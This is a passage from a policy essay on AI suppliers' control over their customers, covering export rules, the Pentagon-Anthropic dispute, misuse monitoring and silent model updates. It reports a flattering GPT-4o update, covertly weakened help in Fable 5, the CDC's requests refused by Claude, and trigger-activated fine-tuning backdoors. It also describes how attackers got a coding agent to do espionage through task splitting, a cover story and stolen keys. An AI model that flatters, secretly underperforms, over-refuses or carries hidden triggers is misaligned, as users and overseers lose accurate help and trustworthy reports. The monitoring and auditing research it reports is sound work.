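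Cutting off servicing to Chinese chipmakers could also do harm well outside China. The memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, and a sudden end to servicing would cut their output. AI systems need large amounts of memory, and memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. China could also retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China's response disrupted supplies and shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

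### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach. Stanciuc reports that in November a spokesperson told POLITICO that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection on 25 November during a visit to Beijing. Two days later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

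The European Union joined the criticism on 30 November, when its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" shortly before a technology summit on 2 December. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online collected these remarks in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The allies are clearly divided on this bill, though Beijing also has an interest in making them look divided.

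The sponsors had already answered in April that the bill tries diplomacy first. It gives allies time to act, and an ally that adopts matching rules can have the American ones lifted. Chris Griswold of American Compass, a conservative think tank that endorsed the bill, wanted alignment "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary". This approach would satisfy an ally that wanted more time, but it does not meet the Dutch objection, because the Netherlands could avoid American control over its exports only by adopting Washington's policy. Scott gave his approval the day after the summit.

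Even willing allies might struggle to meet the deadline. CSIS says that Japan and the Netherlands would both need lengthy legislative work to join such a scheme, and that the American agency responsible for export controls has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The 240 days in the committee text would have eased this problem a little, but the December deal removed them.

The Netherlands matters to the outcome because the engineers, the spare parts and most of the knowledge are there. Washington can threaten ASML with penalties or cut off its American components, but it cannot check every remote session between a Dutch engineer and a Chinese factory. It needs Dutch officials to enforce the rule, and they may not try very hard if their government considers it illegitimate. ASML could also face conflicting orders, since China issued regulations in April 2026 that allow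 it to take countermeasures against foreign laws it regards as unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction.

### How fast China can replace the service

Supporters and opponents of refusing service agree that China depends heavily on foreign chipmaking tools. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China cannot make its own chips without them and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography production meets about 1% of the country's needs. The two sides disagree about how much faster China would close the gap if the service stopped.

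Suppose, for illustration, that China would need ten years to replace ASML if servicing continued and six if it ended. Refusing service would give the United States six years in which Chinese factories struggled, but after that China would no longer need ASML. Continuing service would keep China dependent for ten years, but its factories would run well during that time. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive would refuse service, while someone who expects the rivalry to last for decades, or who thinks China would replace ASML within two years of a refusal, might prefer to continue it.

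Nobody knows how much continued sales discourage substitution, but some evidence suggests that they can't keep a customer dependent if its government is determined to switch to domestic suppliers. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. ASML was still selling DUV machines there, so access to foreign tools had not persuaded Beijing to stop building its own. Similarly, in September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

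The equipment rule also shows the limits of that determination. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with factories in China, received one-year waivers to keep importing foreign DUV machines. Beijing can order factories to buy local lithography machines, but there are not yet enough to buy. Continued sales probably do little to change the government's plans, though they may slow the factories that have to carry out those plans. The experience of Chinese factories that lost American engineers in 2022 is better evidence of how quickly local staff can take over servicing.

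### Whether an unused dependence gives any leverage

Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the customer believes that the supplier might stop service, and that it will continue if the customer does what it asks. If Washington refuses service permanently, it can still reduce China's output, but China would gain nothing by making concessions. Washington also lacks leverage if it will never stop the service, because China then has no reason to expect a cutoff.

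Advocates of dependence have trouble explaining when to use the leverage it gives. CSIS, for example, says that continued exports preserve leverage but does not describe a situation in which the United States should use it. The risks it warns of, higher memory prices and Chinese retaliation, are good reasons for any president to hold back, and Chinese officials who read the same warnings may doubt that a president would act. Selling may still be worthwhile for the revenue and the spread of American technical standards, but these commercial benefits would not stop China from using the chips however it liked.

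A licence requirement at least lets officials make conditional threats. They could allow repairs at a factory that makes memory for consumer goods and refuse them at one that makes AI chips for the military, or approve visits for six months at a time. Some proposals for chips that need renewed permission to run would build a similar condition into the hardware. The December version of the MATCH Act would require licences for servicing, so it may give Washington a way to bargain with China, even though the bill was written to deny China the service.

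How well this worked would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which would decide the applications. Reuters reported in April that Congress was trying to legislate because the administration had held back new controls and loosened existing ones. China would have little to fear from the licence requirement if the department approved every application. Refusing them all would amount to a ban, and the Chinese factories would then have no reason to wait for permission before training their own repairers.

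## The case against a supplier's hold over its customers

Chinese chip factories have an obvious reason to distrust foreign suppliers, but customers on friendly terms with a supplier can also object to its power. A company that can switch off or alter a system that an army or a hospital relies on has a veto over part of that customer's work, which the customer may never have agreed to. In 2026 the American military made this complaint about Anthropic. Two academics at the University of Surrey made it on behalf of countries that get their best AI from abroad.

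### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a national security version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's security agency gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

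Claude Gov came with looser terms of use than the commercial product. Anthropic let the Department use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, weapons that kill without a human decision).

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another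 supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

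Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing six months for departments that needed to phase them out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He added that Anthropic would continue to serve the Department for up to six months.

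A customer that could not leave quickly would have reason to accept six more months of service from a suspected saboteur, though doing so makes little sense as a security measure. Scientific American reported that Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to operate in the Pentagon's classified systems, and that technicians had to remove it from each connected system. The Treasury, by contrast, had removed Claude within a week. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected little disruption because the Department was already bringing in other AI companies, though he acknowledged the difficulty of having relied on one provider for classified networks.

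### The switch that Anthropic did not have

The label comes from laws against sabotage. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) notes that when Congress passed one of these laws in 2018, it gave as examples the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. The Department therefore needed a reason to think an American company might sabotage American systems.

In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. He also warned that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

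Michael gave the court two incidents as evidence. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to telephone them for permission to make an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it. The first incident is the stronger evidence. A commander who had to call Anthropic for permission during a battle could fairly describe that as a veto, although the software would not have forced the commander to wait for an answer.

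Anthropic replied with sworn statements from two executives, including its chief science officer. They said the company hands a finished model to the Department or one of its contractors. Cloud companies and the Department then test it, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Department decides whether to put it into service. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model and submit it for the same tests and approval.

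The government produced no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. They now feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it.

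This fear is more plausible than the original one, since pre-release tests can miss things and a developer that wanted to hide something would know a good deal about how to do it. But this is true of every AI developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Department could also keep its existing model if it distrusted the new one. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract without objecting. The risk is a good reason to test carefully and have a second supplier, but not to single out the one company that had stated its objections openly.

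The court record contains one case in which Anthropic's safeguards hindered a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Customers are much more likely to have this kind of problem than to face sabotage. A supplier sets its safeguards for the general public, so a specialist customer has to ask for an exception.

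### Two courts and two answers

The Department had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the label did not fit, because the law is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

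The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, was more willing to trust the Department. It declined to suspend the label on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

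On 25 September those two judges upheld the label, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. But if unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough, the Department could apply the label to almost any AI company it fell out with. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

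On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Until it does, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling went against the wider ban, which covered use by other agencies and in contractors' unrelated business. The same appeals court would hear appeals under the Kill Switch Act. It took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even after shortening the schedule at the company's request, so a company or customer that lost a model to an emergency order might wait a long time for a ruling.

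### What isolation costs the supplier

Anthropic's best defence was that it had no remote switch over the Pentagon's use of Claude, although many safety researchers want developers to have one. The isolation that rules out such a switch also prevents the company from checking whether the Pentagon respects its terms. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but only the customer's side can see the scores, and the scoring software cannot block anything. If an agency used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, Anthropic would have to learn about it from the agency itself, a contractor or a leak.

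The "veto" was therefore a promise in a contract. If the Department broke it, Anthropic could sue or decline to supply the next model, but the existing model would keep working. Anthropic could not make any of the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe. An inspector inside the government could read the risk scores without giving the company a way to switch the model off. That would be some improvement, though Anthropic would have to trust the inspector.

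Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, argues that because threats change, the Department needs the legal right to modify its AI systems with or without the contractor's help.

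Trope's point is persuasive, and it applies to any supplier, even an agreeable one. Thayer's point seems weaker here, because the Department had accepted the two restrictions when it began using Claude Gov and could plan around them. A limit that both sides know about when they sign is much easier to tolerate than a supplier's power to change the system later. The Pentagon complained about such a power, but its supplier had only the agreed limits. Customers of ordinary hosted models, however, are exposed to later changes by the supplier.

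### The same complaint from countries

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) is mainly about those customers. It starts from the suspension of June 2026, when businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. These users had a stronger grievance than the Pentagon because they had never agreed to let the US Commerce Department decide whether their software would keep working.

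Woodward and Rogoyski think this matters most for cyber security. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, such models had made almost no progress. If attackers can rent this ability, defenders will want it too, and a foreign government can take it away within days. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

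The obvious answer is for each country to train its own leading model, but they consider this out of reach for all but a handful. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models, and the cost of staying at the front grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At those rates, a country that matched the leaders today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money three years from now. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a combination of six measures instead:

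- negotiated guarantees of access from the countries that produce the models;
- national control over inference, which means running a finished model;
- open-weight models as a hedge against losing the closed ones;
- capability that countries in a region build and share;
- long-term investment in skilled people;
- continued spending on basic cyber security.

The guarantees are the weakest of these options when a country most needs them, because a government that believes it faces an emergency may break them. They could still be worth having if they required notice or exempted hospitals and power companies. National control over inference keeps sensitive data at home, but it does not protect access to a closed model unless the developer provides a copy, as Anthropic does for the Pentagon. For most countries, it will work only in combination with open-weight models, as the hospital in Sapporo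 does with Kimi K2.6.

A country that relies on open-weight models gives up some capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 with leading American models, using a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than these scores suggest.

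Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and an American ally might come under pressure not to build its cyber defences on a Chinese model. The ally would also depend on those companies to keep publishing new versions.

Spending on basic security is probably the best value, since it is useful whichever models a country can use. Regional sharing and training take years, and a shared computing centre would make countries dependent on the neighbour that hosted it. All six measures together would make a cut-off less damaging, but most countries would still buy their chips from abroad.

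### Whoever commands the supplier

A customer that trusts its supplier also has to trust whoever might control that supplier later. A company that buys an AI developer acquires the developer's access to customers' systems and the power to change the developer's policies. Google and Amazon's cloud division each owned at least 10% of Anthropic's shares in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most leading AI developers carry an unusual amount of debt for their income, and that market forces, as well as governments, could interrupt supply. A developer in financial trouble might have to accept a buyer that its customers would not have chosen.

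A government can take control of a supplier without buying it. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have left Anthropic's owners in place but overridden their decision about how the military could use Claude. The administration objected to a private company's veto in February, then used an export order in June to exercise a much more effective veto over other people's software. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that any state with legal authority over a hub will behave this way. Even a developer's sincere promise never to abuse its position can't bind the government that regulates it.

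### When the customer is the danger

The best reply to these complaints is that some customers are dangerous, and suppliers of hosted models sometimes catch them. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had tricked the model by presenting the work as a test of the organisations' defences. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run their own copy of a model, no supplier would have been watching. The testers also found that Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

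Woodward and Rogoyski are right that an organisation can contain AI on its own computers, and that many recent risks came from careless deployment. A careful hospital or ministry can oversee its own use of AI, but a spy agency or criminal group with its own copy does not want to. A supplier cannot always tell these customers apart until it sees what they do.

The reply also applies to the uses that Anthropic refused. Mass surveillance would harm people other than the customer, so the customer's consent doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" gives those people little protection if the law is out of date and the government that wants the surveillance also interprets the law. Many people would still prefer elected officials to set these limits instead of a company, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Department. But a company that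 declines to sell something is not making a military decision, and a customer that finds the terms unacceptable can use another supplier.

This reasoning supports refusing certain uses in advance, and watching for serious abuse where the supplier hosts the model. It gives much less support to a switch that a supplier or its government can use on law-abiding customers without notice or agreed rules. The reasoning also depends on other suppliers drawing similar lines. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. Amodei called the deal's reported safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff. In a statement Anthropic published six days later, he apologised for the memo's tone and offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost.

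## What suppliers can see and change after deployment

Monitoring for abuse is worthwhile only if the supplier notices it in time to act. A supplier that hosts a model has the records it needs to detect abuse and can change the model overnight. But it may still miss signs of abuse in its own logs, and its changes to the model can mislead outsiders who try to check its work.

### What the supplier records and flags

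The developer of a hosted model can usually record the prompt, the answer and details of the account, such as how customers pay and where they connect from. Safety classifiers check requests as they arrive. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Fable 5, that model's classifiers look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, the model either refuses it or passes it to an older, weaker model and tells the user.

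A classifier that reads one request at a time will miss harm that builds up over many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played invented people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud became visible only when someone compared many conversations.

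Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 and its successors for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Automated systems search the stored data for signs of misuse. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that it overrode existing agreements to store nothing.

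When Anthropic suspects abuse, it uses account details to work out which accounts are linked and who controls them. It can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. Bans work less well against an organisation with spare accounts. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators moved to a second set. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

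Attackers can also make their requests appear to come from a real customer by stealing its API key, the password that lets the customer's software use its account. One group of extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An activist hacker ran a campaign entirely on stolen keys for a month, which is also Anthropic's minimum storage period.

### What Anthropic noticed in September 2025

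The state-backed espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 is a good test of monitoring because the attackers were skilled and the company published a detailed account. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers split their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. This and a cover story about testing defences fooled the model for long enough to start the campaign. Their sustained activity, with thousands of requests and at times several per second, eventually gave them away.

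Anthropic noticed the attacks in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigation confirmed a handful of successful break-ins among the roughly 30 targets. At one technology company, the attackers had directed Claude to search internal databases, extract data and sort it by its value to an intelligence service.

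Closing an attacker's account cuts off their access to Claude but doesn't remove them from networks they have already breached. In one example from the report, Claude created a hidden user account that would let the attackers return, and Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams. The warnings to victims may therefore have done more good than the bans. Anthropic could warn the victims because it had records of whom the attackers had targeted.

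The attack was fast. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in one example, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database in another. A supplier that needs a day to react may be too late to protect the first victim, though it can still protect later ones. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it went unnoticed.

The company later improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted similar methods, but that it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain why it found none. Anthropic says that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose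 safeguards they considered weaker. But a company can report only the misuse it finds, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody used Fable for malicious hacking.

### Letting customers keep the records

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept the 30-day rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative Anthropic offered them in September 2026. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for patterns of misuse and send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. No Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no stored records, so for now Anthropic cannot review those customers' past traffic.

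OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system. OpenAI staff would see only an alert's category and severity, and would use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer would see the full alert and could choose to share more.

Both systems should work well against stolen keys, because a customer such as a bank wants to know if someone is misusing its account. They are less suited to cases where the customer is the one misusing the model. A spy agency that received an alert about its own spying would learn what to avoid. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also gets a signal, but its staff would have to judge the case without seeing the evidence unless the customer agreed. Anthropic limits the risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Even so, both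 companies have accepted that they will see less of what their most sensitive customers do, and a developer sees nothing of what happens on an isolated copy such as the Pentagon's.

### Fine-tuning as a checkpoint

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's platform must give the developer the training examples, and the developer keeps the resulting model on its own computers. The developer can therefore inspect the examples before training and test the model before the customer can use it. With an open-weight model, the customer can fine-tune without the developer seeing the examples or the resulting model.

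The checks matter because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes with only a few examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examines attacks in which each training example looks harmless. In some of them, the fine-tuned model also passes ordinary safety tests and misbehaves only when the attacker writes to it in a particular way. Basic content filters missed every attack in the study.

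Egler and colleagues instead had an AI agent audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, run a standard set of harmful requests, and adapt those requests to whatever trick it suspected. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless models, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

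With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of the harmless ones. Reading the training data alone caught 23.1%, and running the standard requests alone caught 19.4%. But when the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught only 6.2%, while a smaller set caught 45.3%.

These rates would be hard to manage on a busy platform. Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the 1% setting, the developer would catch about 56 attacks, miss 44, and receive about 999 false alarms, or 18 for every attack caught. Some of the false alarms would be useful, since harmless training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and the agent sometimes noticed this. The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because it is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. The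 agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model, so a current one might do better, though attackers have newer models too.

A developer can inspect customers' fine-tuning data only while they tune models on its platform. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and some of its customers will probably tune open-weight models instead. No developer will then be able to see their training data.

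### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty model update that the company released and withdrew within about five days. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

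Few other products allow a correction that fast on that scale. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a good earlier version, and because millions of people could recognise flattery. A fault that appeared only in rare medical questions might have lasted much longer. The rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the problem because none of them measured flattery. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A trial with a small number of users went well, perhaps because people like being flattered. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

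OpenAI also chose not to announce the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle. It delivered the faulty update in two days, and ordinary users could not decline it. OpenAI then used the same connection to repair the model within days. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to hold back a release.

### Limits that users could not see

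Anthropic used the same kind of control deliberately when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card (the developer's report on its safety tests) that Fable would give weakened help with building advanced AI. Users would receive an answer but would not be told that the help had been weakened. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran.

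Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic and said the limits would not help the developers most willing to break its rules. A hidden limit is harder to get around than an open refusal, because the user doesn't know when to try again. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

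By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limits visible. Fable now either refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker model, and it shows the user which it has done.

The most serious problem for oversight was the effect on testing. An outside researcher who measured how well Fable could do AI research, a skill many safety researchers want to track, would have received the weakened answers and might have reported that the model was less capable than it was. The public learned of the policy only because Anthropic disclosed it. Another supplier could do the same without saying so, and a tester with ordinary access would have trouble proving it.

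### Audits that go out of date

Even honest updates can invalidate an audit. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a result would last that long by repeating one audit over 13 months. Models from five developers read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each experiment, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied.

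Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route and under the same dated name. The prompts were identical in both tests, but GPT-4.1's average offer to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua exceeded its average offer to founders from less famous universities by 16,950 euros in the first test and 12,966 euros in the second. Facchini suspects that OpenAI changed how it ran the model but cannot prove this, partly because the first test did not record which version answered.

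Replacements for the other models also favoured founders from the famous universities, sometimes in a new way. DeepSeek's older model usually gave these founders more money, about 30,000 euros extra among those it funded. Its successor gave them only about 9,400 euros extra, but their lead in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at investment size would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

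All 16 tests on the original pitch showed the same preference, so Facchini recommends auditing several models together for biases they are likely to share. Such audits would help a regulator decide what to look for, but an employer would still need to know how its own model behaves, and employers get little warning of changes. Developers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the developer gave less notice than it had promised. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's January shutdown three months ahead instead of six.

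A customer that runs its own copy of a model has an advantage because it knows when that copy changes. An audit of the model in the Sapporo hospital remains accurate until the hospital changes something.

Published safety tests of hosted models have the same weakness as bias audits. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers of hosted models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the published tests. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, but users had to take its word that this version was answering them. DeepSeek used a single model name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

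Six of the nine developers also had terms that ban or could discourage independent performance tests. Abraham and Bucknall think the missing link is a matter of choice. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return to exactly the same version.

### Checking which model answers

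Researchers have found cheaper ways to detect a change from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers collect a batch of replies and compare its averages with those of an earlier batch. They then shuffle the replies between the two batches many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

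In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, so cloud companies that host such models probably alter them too. The method can't tell whether a change comes from a new model or from new chips or software. It also requires the supplier to reveal the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so.

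*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text of the answers. It calculates how likely the named model would have been to write each one, and checks for answers that would be unusual under any legitimate supplier settings. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. It wrongly flagged honest suppliers at most 6.9% of the time. The calculation requires a copy of the named model, so outsiders can use it for open-weight models but generally not for closed ones.

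Resellers do sometimes substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often to people who cannot afford or reach the official service. Some resellers' models scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official versions, while others scored lower. Safety tests of the official model are therefore a poor guide to the safety of what these customers are using.

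Established developers may do it too. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who was uploading surveillance footage of a particular person, and who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military. If the account is right, Moonshot's customers were wrong about which model they were using and which country their data went to. The Sapporo hospital was safe from this because it runs Moonshot's model on its own server.

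### How regulators handle changing devices and cars

Two American regulators have already dealt with products that change after sale. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In a plan for an AI device, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

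A plan like this might not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update, which passed OpenAI's existing tests, but it would have forced the company to define acceptable changes beforehand. A new training signal based on users' ratings might have fallen outside them. The approach suits a device that reads chest scans, because the FDA and the maker can agree on what it is for. A plan would be much harder to write for a model that people use for everything from legal advice to companionship.

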